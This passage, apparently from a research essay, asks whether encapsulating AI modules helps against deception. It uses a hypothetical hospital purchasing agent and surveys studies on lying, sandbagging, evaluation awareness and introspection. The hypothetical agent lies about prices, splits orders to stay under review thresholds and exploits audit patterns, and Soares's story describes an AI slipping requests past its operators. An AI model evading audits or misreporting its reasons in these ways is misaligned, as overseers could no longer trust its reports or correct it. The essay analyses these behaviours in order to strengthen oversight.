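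Even when a probe fails, it may be easy to replace. Tsatsos used only 450 labelled requests, and fitting such a probe takes very little computation. A hospital that kept its labelled examples could fit new probes after every update. So Carruthers was right that some monitors have to change along with the module, but that maintenance is no reason for the module's workings to stay hidden.

Forgetting the maintenance is the greater danger, because an outdated probe still produces scores, and low scores can be mistaken for a sign that nothing is wrong. The engineers would have to run the labelled examples through every probe after each update. They would also need examples that distinguish what a probe is meant to detect from words associated with it. The probes that Tsatsos tested raised false alarms on 29 to 42 per cent of a second set of requests, which sounded harmful but were harmless. A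 probe for supply shortages might similarly respond to an advertisement promising no shortages.

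## Would keeping information from a module make deception harder?

Tests and probes work best on an agent that behaves the same whether or not anyone is checking. A deceptive agent may behave well only when its overseers are likely to be checking.

Deception means causing an overseer to hold a false belief because doing so serves the system's objective. Suppose training has left the purchasing agent with an objective that favours one supplier. The agent buys that supplier's overpriced gloves and tells the managers that nobody offered a lower price. To lie like this selectively, and keep getting away with it, the agent needs four things:

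1. an objective that the lie serves, which here is more orders for the favourite supplier;
2. a model of what the managers believe and would find plausible;
3. an estimate of how likely they are to check the order;
4. a way to use all of these in one decision.

*Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) points out that psychologists connect lying with theory of mind. But simpler systems can show some deceptive behavior without it. In the diamonds and ghosts experiment, the player trained with ordinary reward learned to misbehave only where its trainers couldn't check. It relied on a flag in its input and didn't need a model of anyone's beliefs.

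Encapsulation could remove the fourth item. Engineers may not know that the agent has a bad objective, and to write clearly, a reporter needs some model of what managers believe. But the engineers could keep the objective and this model in separate modules. The planner, which has the preference for a supplier, would receive nothing about the managers or their audits, and the reporter, which has the model of the managers, wouldn't receive the planner's preference.

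Training can still combine information that the barrier keeps apart. If the engineers train both modules on the managers' approval, the reporter may learn to stress price when the price was low and reliability when the price was high, because such reports get more approval. Neither module would have all four items while it ran.

### Hiding the audit flag

Information theory puts an exact limit on what a barrier achieves. Let $A$ be whether the managers will audit an order, $X$ everything the planner receives about it, and $D$ the planner's decision. The mutual information between $A$ and $X$ is the amount by which $X$ reduces uncertainty about $A$, measured in bits:

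$$I(A; X) = H(A) - H(A \mid X).$$

If the planner is encapsulated, the audit flag can affect its decision only through $X$. The data processing inequality then states that

$$I(A; D) \le I(A; X).$$

However capable the planner is, its decisions can't depend on the audits more than its inputs do.

If the inputs carry no information about the audits, the planner will cheat at the same rate on audited and unaudited orders. If 3 per cent of its orders are dishonest, a sample of 100 audited orders has a $1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 95$ per cent chance of including at least one dishonest order. The audits would therefore be a fair sample of the planner's conduct, although the barrier wouldn't make the planner honest.

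In practice, the inputs usually carry something. Suppose half of the hospital's orders are for drugs, and the managers audit 90 per cent of drug orders and 10 per cent of the others. They therefore audit half of all orders, and $H(A)$ is 1 bit. The engineers hide the audit flag, but the planner needs to know what kind of product it is ordering. Once it has the product type, the remaining uncertainty is

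$$H(A \mid \text{type}) = -0.9 \log_2 0.9 - 0.1 \log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits},$$

so the product type still gives away 0.53 of the 1 bit.

Suppose the planner gains 1 point from a successful lie and loses 4 points when the managers catch a lie. If the chance of an audit is $p$, and audits always expose lies, the expected gain from lying is $(1 - p) - 4p = 1 - 5p$, which is positive only when $p$ is below 20 per cent.

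| What the planner receives | When lying pays | Average gain per order | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audit flag | On every unaudited order | 0.50 | None |
| The product type only | On everything except drugs | 0.25 | 10% |
| Neither | Never | 0 | None told |

Hiding the flag halves the gain and, more usefully, lets the managers catch some of the lies. At 200 orders a day, the planner would lie in 100 of them and the managers would catch about ten. But a single dishonest order for an expensive scanner would still have a 90 per cent chance of getting through.

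The engineers also have to consider the planner's inputs together. If the managers audited drugs on even dates and everything else on odd dates, neither the product type nor the date alone would carry any information about the audits, but the two together would reveal every audit.

### The audit rule in the weights

A planner can exploit the product type only if it has some version of the rule that managers mostly audit drugs. The planner doesn't have to receive that rule while it runs, because training may already have stored the rule in its weights.

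Suppose the engineers lowered the planner's score in training whenever an audit exposed an unjustified order. Bad drug orders would have lowered its score nine times as often as bad glove orders. The planner could learn to buy drugs carefully and gloves from the supplier it favours without ever receiving an audit flag. Hiding the flag when the hospital starts using the agent would be too late to prevent this, and inspecting the planner's inputs wouldn't reveal the problem.

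A stored rule can go out of date. If the managers quietly move most of their audits from drugs to gloves, the planner will keep lying about gloves and get caught. The managers could also wait until the agent has placed its orders, then draw audits at random, at the same rate for every product. No input can carry information about a draw that hasn't happened yet, so $I(A; X)$ is zero for any planner, encapsulated or not. But the managers would then have to audit either fewer drug orders, where mistakes are most dangerous, or many more orders overall.

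### When the whole prompt looks like a test

Random draws don't solve a similar problem in testing models before release. Developers put a model in invented situations to find out how it would behave in real ones. If the model can tell the difference, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, it may behave well only in the invented ones.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before their developers release them. In December 2026 it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which warns that several properties overseers rely on are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developers intend. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report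 on AISI's findings. According to the same news report, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching.

A model can consider that a situation might be a test without acting on the idea. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to measure how often models do act on it. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema complains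 that Anthropic has published almost nothing about which way those choices changed, or by how much. The direction matters because a model that becomes more careful when it suspects a test would make the results too reassuring, while one that plays along with an obviously fictional crime could make them too alarming.

Interpreting the 96 per cent figure also requires knowing how often the model suspects a test in real use. Suppose half of its tasks are tests. If it also suspects a test in 96 per cent of real tasks, its suspicion carries no information about which tasks are tests. If it suspects a test in only 5 per cent of real tasks, its suspicion carries about 0.74 bits.

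Engineers have no single input they could withhold to keep such a model from detecting a test, because the evidence is spread over the whole prompt. In a test of the purchasing agent, it might be a supplier with no history, or an email that explains a temptation too neatly. Each of these is also an ordinary input that the planner might need.

Engineers can narrow a module's inputs. A planner that receives only the stock, the budget and a price forecast has far less evidence of whether it is being tested than one that reads every email. The engineers could test it on last month's real figures, which would look just like this month's. But the planner would miss useful news in the emails, such as a warehouse fire, and Fodor's argument about global reasoning suggests that the engineers can't know in advance which emails matter.

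Some differences between tests and real use would remain. A planner could place honest orders up to £1 million and dishonest ones above that. It would pass any test that used only smaller orders. The engineers can't hide the size of an order from the module that places it, so to catch the dishonesty they would have to think of testing a larger one.

### Cutting out the part that deceives

Engineers could instead try to remove deception itself. The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed in 2021 that they look for the modules responsible for unwanted traits, such as deceiving people or pursuing the network's own goals, and set those modules' weights to zero. He called this module pruning.

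Ngo thought identifying a harmful module might be easier than reading a network's specific thoughts. Neuroscientists can often say what a brain region is for without knowing how it works, and engineers might need no more than that to decide what to remove. If the removal damaged useful abilities, they could train the network further on carefully chosen material, in the hope of restoring those abilities without recreating the harmful module. He also suggested that it might help to train a network to misbehave in limited ways first, so that the misbehaviour would collect in a module that engineers could then delete. Later training methods did something similar with knowledge of virology and biology.

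Ngo noted that his proposal requires specialisation but not encapsulation. He was also unsure whether such modules existed. Researchers had found groups of neurons with recognisable functions, but also single neurons that responded to several unrelated things.

### Where a lie takes shape

Researchers have since looked for the parts of language models that matter most in deception. Huan and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and 1,024 attention heads. They gave it instructions such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" and recorded which word each layer favoured at each position. A few formatting markers between the question and the answer mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reply. At these markers, the middle and later layers already favoured candidates such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne".

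The researchers then switched off parts of the model over 200 examples and found that layers 10 to 15 were the most critical. The markers picked up the subject of the question around layer 10 and the instruction to lie around layers 11 and 12. The position that produces the first word of the answer collected the result around layer 13. Blocking either the subject or the instruction from reaching the markers disrupted the lie. *Representations in Motion* (2026) reports a similar location in its own experiments, where the most influential heads were in layers 13 to 15.

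Huan and colleagues searched for the most important heads and found 12, out of 1,024, whose removal reduced lying to the rate at which the model got the same questions wrong when it was trying to answer honestly. They also found a direction in the model's activations that separated lying from honesty. Pushing the activations along it raised the share of honest answers from 20 to 60 per cent, even though the model was still instructed to lie. The model's score on a broad set of exam questions fell only from 61.3 to 59.7 per cent.

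This result supports module pruning less than it seems to, because an instructed lie lacks most of what makes deception strategic. The experiment gave the model no goal that lying about the capital of Australia would serve, and no audit to avoid. The 12 heads may mainly have carried the lying instruction to the position where the model formed its answer, since attention heads move information between positions. If so, the experiment kept the instruction from reaching that computation, and its success is better evidence that blocking information can reduce lying than that a deception module exists.

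Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, studied deception that nobody asked for. They built five settings in which it paid to deceive: a card game with bluffing, a guide paid for each instruction in a maze, a used-car sale, a negotiation over a job offer, and an investment adviser who earned the highest commission on the worst product. Four models wrote out their reasoning before acting. For each of many points in that reasoning, the researchers kept the text so far, had the model continue it 50 times, and counted how many continuations ended in deception. If $\hat{p}(k)$ is that fraction after sentence $k$, the effect of the sentence is

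$$\Delta_k = \hat{p}(k) - \hat{p}(k-1).$$

If 10 of 50 continuations are deceptive before a sentence and 40 of 50 after it, $\Delta_k$ is 0.6. The researchers treated any value above 0.3 as a point of commitment. Between 16 and 58 per cent of deceptive runs had one, depending on the model, and on average it came roughly 60 per cent of the way through the reasoning. In the other runs, no sentence they measured raised the chance of deception that much.

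They then replaced the activations of selected heads during the committing sentence with activations from an honest continuation. They selected these heads, 0.8 to 8.3 per cent of each model's total, using only the card game. In the other four settings, replacing their activations lowered the average probability of each token in the deceptive sentence by 31 to 77 per cent, while doing the same to random heads usually lowered it by less than 15 per cent. One small set of heads therefore matters both for bluffing at cards and for selling a faulty car, which is the best evidence so far that something about deception is both localised and general.

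The practical effect was smaller. Making one deceptive sentence less likely still lets the model deceive with different wording. When the researchers pushed one model's activations in an honest direction for the first 50 tokens of each continuation, deception fell from 63.0 to 51.9 per cent. They regard this as a lower bound on the reduction, since they stopped pushing so early. Some of their labels are also rough. In the maze, any advice off the shortest path counted as deception, even if it was an honest mistake.

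Deception may also change how ordinary parts work together. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. They gave four models 400 exam questions, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. They linked two attention heads if their activity was strongly correlated across questions, and grouped the heads by these links.

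When the models sandbagged, the share of the average head's possible links that were within its group fell by between 0.31 and 1.66 percentage points in all 16 combinations of model and grouping method. In Mistral-24B, for example, the share fell from 7.0 to 5.9 per cent under one method. Rewording the honest instructions changed the share by at most 0.24 points. Switching off the heads that had lost the most links recovered more of the models' hidden ability than switching off random heads, and it lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points.

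The same heads were present and active in both conditions, so this looks more like a change in how shared parts work together than like a dormant module becoming active. The study doesn't settle which it is, because a small deception module could itself cause the loosening. One of the four models, gpt-oss-20b, was a mixture-of-experts model, but the researchers examined only its attention heads, not its experts.

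Ngo's plan also depends on the module not growing back. Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, tested this in DistilGPT-2, a model with only 82 million parameters. He identified features that responded more to false statements than to true ones, removed up to 50 of them, retrained the model, and repeated this ten times. The deception score dropped after every removal and recovered after every round of retraining. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 41.5 to 56.5.

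Kapelko concludes that deception is distributed through the network and entangled with its other abilities. His experiment does not establish this because it tests Ngo's plan too harshly. Ngo would have retrained the network on trustworthy material, but Kapelko retrained it only on deceptive statements, so it predictably learned to produce them again. He also did not remove random features for comparison, so the retraining alone may have damaged the network's language.

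### Deception from harmless parts

In 2023, the AI researcher Nate Soares raised another objection, which would apply even if engineers could find and remove every part that looked deceptive. He argued that an AI deceives because deceiving people would in fact advance its objective. An AI that is good at finding and exploiting useful facts will tend to find this one too, and it can do so by combining ways of thinking that are harmless on their own.

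He illustrated this with a story about an AI that designs experiments for a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it to shut down any thought about how the operators review its work. The story then goes roughly like this:

1. A routine check for problems turns up a pattern. Long instructions lead to long delays, which are in fact caused by the operators' reviews.
2. The AI tries to work out which instructions cause delays, but the attempt stalls because it leads towards thoughts about the operators.
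3. A general monitoring process detects the stall and tries a method that has worked on other problems. It translates the situation into an abstract graph, like those the AI uses for strategy games and network routing.
4. A search of the graph finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen smaller requests first.

In Soares's example, the solution works because it gets the instructions past the reviewers, but the AI never has a thought that its training would have blocked. Its safeguards had never needed to work on graphs, and extending them to graphs might have damaged its ability to play games. Soares stressed that the details were fanciful, but he argued that any set of mental tools good enough for difficult research can combine in ways its designers didn't foresee.

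The hospital's agent could do something similar with much less ingenuity. Suppose managers review every order above £5,000, which adds three days. The planner is supposed to avoid delays, and splitting orders is a normal way to do that, so it splits a £9,000 order from the supplier it favours into two orders of £4,500. The managers' review list stays empty, so they believe the agent has bought nothing large. An engineer looking for a module to prune would find only arithmetic and scheduling. The 12 heads in Llama would not show the engineer what to look for, because the planner never has to compose a false sentence.

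Soares argued that an early system may avoid deception because it has few ways of arriving at it, and training can block those. As the system gets better at recombining what it has learned, it gains new ways to deceive. On this view, the experiments on models with 8 billion parameters, or 82 million, are weak evidence about whether removing information would work in a much more capable model.

### What a barrier can stop

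Encapsulation is one reply to this argument, because a module can't apply a way of thinking to information it never receives. In Soares's story, the graph included the individual operators and how carefully each tended to check. If the part of the AI that searched the graph had received no information about operators, weekdays or delays, it could not have found the right weekday, however good it was at searching.

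A barrier has an advantage over training a model to avoid deceptive thoughts, because it doesn't depend on recognising them. A safeguard that watches for such thoughts has to recognise them in every form they might take, including forms nobody has seen yet. With a barrier, the data processing inequality means that nothing the module does with its inputs can increase the information they carry about what was withheld, so the limit is the same however well the module plans.

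A more capable module can get closer to the limit. A weak planner might ignore the product type and behave as if audits were random, while a stronger one might use all 0.53 bits. Engineers who saw the weak planner behave well would therefore be wrong to assume that a stronger successor with the same inputs would too. It is safer to calculate how much the inputs could reveal about audits and assume that the planner will use all of it.

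That calculation requires someone to have noticed the connection. In the split-order case, the planner needs delivery times, which also carry information about reviews. The engineers could remove the three-day delay from the planner's data by measuring delivery times from the date of approval instead of the date of the order, but only if they realised that the delay was a sign of review. The planner would also lose useful information, because it needs to know when gloves arrive three days late, whatever the reason.

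Soares argues that restrictions of this kind become crippling if they go far enough. Training an AI to avoid openly deceptive thoughts does little harm to its abilities, because few tasks need such thoughts. Stopping it from recombining useful ideas in new ways would take away much of what makes it intelligent. Soares was writing about training against patterns of thought, but his objection also applies to barriers on information, for the reasons Fodor gave about reasoning in general.

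How much a barrier would limit an AI's usefulness depends on the work. An AI that designs new experiments may need to connect any two things it has learned, and a barrier strict enough to prevent deception might leave it unable to do the research. Routine purchasing needs far fewer connections, so the hospital could withhold the audit records, the managers' calendars and the review dates from its planner and still use it to buy gloves.

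Soares saw two ways to solve the problem. One is to understand an AI's thinking well enough to ensure that it never combines its ideas into a deception, which he considered much harder than most people assumed. The other is to make sure that deception would not advance the AI's objective.

The hospital's audits show what the latter might involve. In the earlier example, lying gained the planner points on average only when the chance of an audit was below 20 per cent, yet the managers audited 90 per cent of drug orders and 10 per cent of the rest. If they audited a random 25 per cent of every kind of order, the planner would lose an average of 0.25 points per lie, and they would need only half as many audits. These figures hold only if audits expose every lie and the planner's objective counts being caught as a loss of 4 points, and the hospital can't take either for granted. They also depend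 on every successful lie gaining the same number of points. For an order on which a successful lie gained 10 points, the managers would need an audit rate above 71 per cent. They wouldn't have to hide any of these rates from the planner, because having them would give it more reason to be honest.

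## Could encapsulation make a system's own reports less trustworthy?

Managers can use audits to see what a purchasing agent bought, but to find out why, they read explanations from its reporter module. Engineers can withhold the planner module's aims from the reporter so that it can't shape its explanations to suit them, but then it can't report those aims either. The reporter may give managers a false reason without having any information that contradicts that reason.

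### A press secretary without a briefing

The psychologist Robert Kurzban, who with Clark Barrett proposed defining modules by their function, thinks people mislead each other in much this way. His book *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* describes the mind as a set of specialised modules, and calls the one that speaks for the others the "press secretary". Its function is to make a good impression, and accurate information can interfere with that. For example, people tend to avoid learning that they have a serious, untreatable illness. Not knowing can help them, because friends are more likely to help someone who will live to return the favour, and the press secretary can't reveal a diagnosis it never received.

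Kurzban adds that the impression has to be defensible. Someone who is plainly five feet tall gains nothing by claiming to be six feet tall. We should therefore expect the press secretary to be wrong mostly about things that listeners can't easily check, which are the things an overseer most needs reliable reports about.

In 2011, the psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers proposed a related theory that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. A conscious liar may look nervous and has to keep two versions of events in mind. Someone who believes the falsehood avoids both problems, and may be punished less if the falsehood is discovered.

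Replying to them in *Two problems with "self-deception"*, Kurzban (2011) agreed that being wrong can be a social advantage but doubted that there is a "self" to deceive. If one module has the diagnosis and another doesn't, neither has deceived itself. On either account, someone who questions the speaker may find no sign of lying. Kurzban's account offers more hope of finding the truth, because another module may still hold the accurate information. Engineers could build a machine that works like this even if neither theory is right about people.

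### Who puts the two facts together?

Fodor reviewed Kurzban's book in the London Review of Books in 2011 and found its arguments "thoroughly unconvincing". Kurzban explains contradictory beliefs by assigning them to different modules, so that one module holds P, another holds not-P, and none holds both. Fodor replied that a theory that rules out believing "P and not-P" in this way probably rules out many ordinary beliefs too. A person who believes P and believes Q will usually believe "P and Q", and something must have access to both beliefs to join them. Fodor called this an executive, and thought that without one nobody could explain why people's actions are as coherent as they are.

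Fodor also argued that Kurzban was wrong to think modules that switch on and off would simplify an account of people's preferences. Preferences depend on context, so a mind that consulted a list of them would need entries for coffee, wine, coffee in the morning, and so on without end. Fodor pointed out that under Kurzban's proposal, every entry on the list would need its own module.

The bookkeeping objection doesn't apply to the press secretary case, which requires only that the speaking module lack information another module has. The objection about P and Q is a serious one for a theory of people, who do combine their beliefs, but it gives no reason to think an engineered agent would, since engineers can build two modules without connecting them. Suppose P is "the planner chose this supplier because managers seldom audit it" and Q is "the reporter told the managers that the planner chose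 it on price". Anyone who has both facts can see that the report is false, but if no part of the agent has both, an overseer has to put them together.

### A sincere report about gloves

Suppose supplier A quotes £9.40 for a box of gloves and supplier B quotes £9.60. The managers audit 2 per cent of orders from A and 50 per cent of orders from B. The planner has access to these rates and picks A because its orders are audited less often. The reporter receives only the order and its price. Price was the usual reason for a purchase in the reports it was trained on, so it writes that A was chosen for its price.

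An engineer can find the real reason by changing one input at a time:

| What the engineer changes | Planner's choice | Reason in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A, at £9.40 | Price |
| A's quote rises to £10.40 | A, at £10.40 | Price |
| A's audit rate rises to 60 per cent | B, at £9.60 | Price |

Raising the price by a pound did not change the planner's choice, but raising the audit rate reversed it. The reporter outputs the same reason every time, even when A costs 80 pence more than B, because it never receives B's quote.

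A lie detector for a language model looks for signs that the model's statements conflict with its own information. The direction Huan and colleagues found, which separates lies from honest answers, could serve as one. Such a detector should find nothing in this reporter, because the reporter has no information about the audits and the reason it gave is its best estimate.

Training the reporter to be accurate wouldn't solve the problem. Let $M$ be the planner's real reason, $X$ what the reporter receives, and $Y$ its report. The inequality that limited what a planner's decisions could reveal about audits now limits what the managers can learn:

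$$I(M; Y) \le I(M; X).$$

Suppose price decides 80 per cent of orders and light auditing decides the other 20 per cent, and the order and price carry no information about which reason applied. A reporter that must name one reason will be right most often if it always names price. At 200 orders a day, 40 of its daily reports would be false. The engineers could instead train it to state the order and the price, and to say that it has no record of the planner's reason. These reports would be true, though managers would find them less satisfying.

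Whether the false reports count as deception depends on how they arose. If the engineers forgot to connect the two modules, the reports are mistakes. But if training favoured this reporter because talk of price kept the managers from looking into supplier A, then the managers' false belief serves the agent's objective. In that case the agent as a whole is deceiving them, although neither module is lying. A lie detector on the reporter would give the same reading in both cases.

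To catch the problem, the engineers have to inspect the planner or compare it with the reporter. A probe might find the audit rates in the planner's activations, and changing those activations would show whether the rates affected the order. Encapsulation also makes the planner's decisions easy to replay. Suppose one order in five depends on light auditing. If the engineers replay 20 random orders with all the audit rates set equal, the chance that none of them depended on light auditing is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1 per cent. This test works only if the audit rates are inputs to the planner. If training has stored the pattern in the planner's weights as a preference for A, the engineers would have to swap the suppliers' names instead.

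### Planting a thought and asking about it

An ordinary language model could produce false reports of this kind without any engineered barrier, if the computation that produces an explanation lacks access to the one that made the decision. Asking the model won't settle whether it has this access, because its training text contains many descriptions of people's own thoughts, which it can imitate.

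Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether changing the activations of several of Anthropic's Claude models also changed their self-reports. To get a pattern for a word, Lindsey recorded a model's activations on the request "Tell me about" that word and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then added the pattern to the residual stream while the model answered a prompt that said researchers could inject thoughts into it and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

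To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before writing the word itself, and then identify the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 did this on about 20 per cent of trials with the best layer and strength. It never reported an injected thought in 100 control trials. Injecting the same patterns also didn't make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so the patterns weren't just making it more likely to agree.

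Some information about the model's internal state was therefore reaching its reports, but most attempts failed. In one, after Lindsey injected "ocean", the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injected pattern had affected the model's choice of words, but its report was still wrong.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" as the model's earlier reply. When asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before that reply, the model said the word was intentional. Its account of what it had meant to write evidently drew on its earlier activations. This is a real form of access to its own states, but it also means that anything able to alter those activations can alter the account.

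### An alarm that also responds to strange prompts

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argued in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026) that such results had been oversold. They first examined earlier experiments in which models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the initial vectors for the input words matched or beat the models. When Singh and colleagues based the labels on an arbitrary direction unrelated to the text's meaning, the models did little better than if they had always guessed the more common label. A model could pass the original test just by reading the text, as the hospital's reporter can often be right about price by guessing.

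Lindsey's experiment avoids this problem because the text is the same with and without an injection. But in that experiment, "my activations have been altered" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept but its activations were left unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported an injected thought on these trials too. The models still couldn't tell the two kinds of interference apart when the researchers offered "manipulated text" as a third answer. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models Lindsey had used.

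This is a good reason not to take a model's description of what happened to it at face value. It is weaker evidence that parts of a network lack access to each other, because even a general signal that something is unusual has to travel from the altered activations to the answer. Such a signal could be a useful alarm for the hospital, but the managers wouldn't learn from it why the planner chose supplier A.

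### Between the signal and the answer

Two groups have traced how that signal becomes a report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Shortly after the injection, some of the model's features respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress "gate" features in later layers, which otherwise push the model to answer no. Naming the concept depends mostly on different components in still later layers, so a model can report that something is there without being able to identify it.

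Gemma learned its default answer of no in post-training, after it had learned to predict text. Before post-training, it claimed to detect an injection about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was one. Afterwards it raised no false alarms but missed most of the injections. When the researchers removed a direction in the activations associated with refusing requests, detection at one injection strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. Adding a single trained vector raised detection on new concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms. Many of the missed detections therefore seem to reflect a trained habit of denial rather than a lack of information.

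In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a task that needs no judge to interpret the answers. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or nowhere, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 per cent of the time.

| Model | Right position after an injection | Right answer of "none" |
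|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

These figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the researchers used the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. A group of 32 attention heads in the middle layers ("gate heads") affected whether a model reported a position at all, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer helped determine which position. When Zou and colleagues replaced the gate heads' outputs with those they would have had without an injection, the models reported fewer positions, even though the router heads still carried the location. A model can therefore carry correct information to within a few layers of its answer and still not report it.

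### Decodable but unreported

A model's training also affects how much of the information inside it the model can report. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and disturbed its activations on one of them. OLMo's developers publish versions from throughout its training, so the researchers could test the model at different stages. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, a probe identified the disturbed sentence 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1 per cent of the time, the rate expected from guessing. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1 per cent of the time and the model 89.6 per cent.

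So the gap can nearly close without any training aimed at self-reports. But when Rubin and colleagues injected the disturbance at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the same finished model was right only 37.7 per cent of the time. The disturbances were also very strong, at four times the size of a typical activation. Even in a randomly initialised network, a probe could find the disturbed sentence 37.2 per cent of the time, so locating a disturbance may not require any general ability to inspect one's own workings.

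*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes experiments that injected a state associated with pain into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and a probe could read it at the point where the model formed its answer. Training could teach the model to name the state without error. Without that training, no way of asking about the state produced more reports than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

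Anthropic's researchers have looked for the part of a model's activity that its reports do draw on. For each layer $\ell$, they measured how a small change in the residual stream at one token would affect the final layer at that token and later ones, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

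This average gives a direction in the activations for each word in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along a word's direction makes the model more likely to write that word, immediately or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls the patterns made from a few of these directions the J-space. The part of a concept's pattern inside the J-space accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the pattern's variance. When the researchers swapped that part for another concept's, the new concept appeared among the model's top five answers on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest of the pattern, scaled to the same size.

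Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a demonstration that closely resembles the hospital's problem. Researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked what language the passage was in, Claude answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A lie detector that read only the J-space would have found no mismatch, because "French" was both there and in the answer.

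The experiment shows that a model's report and its behaviour can depend on different representations. But the researchers created this mismatch themselves, so it doesn't show how often one arises naturally, and they don't claim to have found encapsulated processors in the model. They warn that misbehaviour might bypass the J-space if training reinforced it until it became automatic. A planner rewarded thousands of times in training for choosing lightly audited suppliers might choose them as automatically as Claude continued the Spanish.

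### Can training produce truthful explanations?

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, created models whose real reasons they could measure. They trained versions of Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 invented characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had hidden weights $p_i$ for five attributes, and the right choice was the option with the higher score:

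$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \, \frac{x_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}}.$$

The fraction puts each attribute $x_i$ on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose there are only two attributes, noise with a weight of −100 and price with a weight of −40. A machine with 0.2 for noise and 0.9 for price scores −56, and one with 0.6 for noise and 0.1 for price scores −64, so the quieter, more expensive machine wins. If a model chose that machine and then said price had mattered most, its report would be false even though its choice was right.

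Partway through training, the weights implied by the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the real ones, but the weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. After further training, the correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers never trained the model on self-reports. They asked for reports and decisions in separate conversations, so the model couldn't work out its weights by reading its past choices. Smaller models in the same family also learned to decide well, but their reports didn't recover in this way.

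To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of models on new characters, one faithful and one unfaithful in each pair, and measured which components mattered for making decisions and which for reporting on them. In the unfaithful models, the components' importance peaked at layer 49 for decisions and layer 38 for reports. In the faithful models, both peaked at layer 38. The researchers suggest that reports become accurate when the model stores its preferences early enough for its existing mechanisms for describing things to use them. In a 14-billion-parameter model, they got markedly better reports by training only the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers.

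This is the best evidence here that a truthful report must share a source with the decision. On a scale where 1 means that the same components mattered in the same proportions for both tasks, the faithful models averaged 0.34 and the unfaithful ones 0.08. The two groups overlapped, so a low score for one model is not strong evidence that its reports are false. A fully separate reporter would share no components with the planner, and if it also received no information about the planner's reasons, any correct explanation it gave would be a guess.

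Even an accurate report can be a guess. A reporter might learn that orders from supplier A usually depend on light auditing and give that reason whenever A's name appears, without drawing on the planner's actual reason. It would keep doing so after the engineers had corrected the planner. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that training on interventions makes models rely less on such shortcuts. To apply this in the hospital, the engineers would change the planner's reason while keeping the supplier and price the same, and train the reporter to describe the new reason.

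Engineers can also train a second model to explain the first. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) took features from Llama-3.1-8B's activations and trained several models to describe what kind of text activates each feature. They inserted the feature directly into the explainer's input, and a language model scored the description from 0 to 100 for its similarity to an existing description.

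| Explainer | Score on new features |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version, trained | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained, best version | 74.1 |
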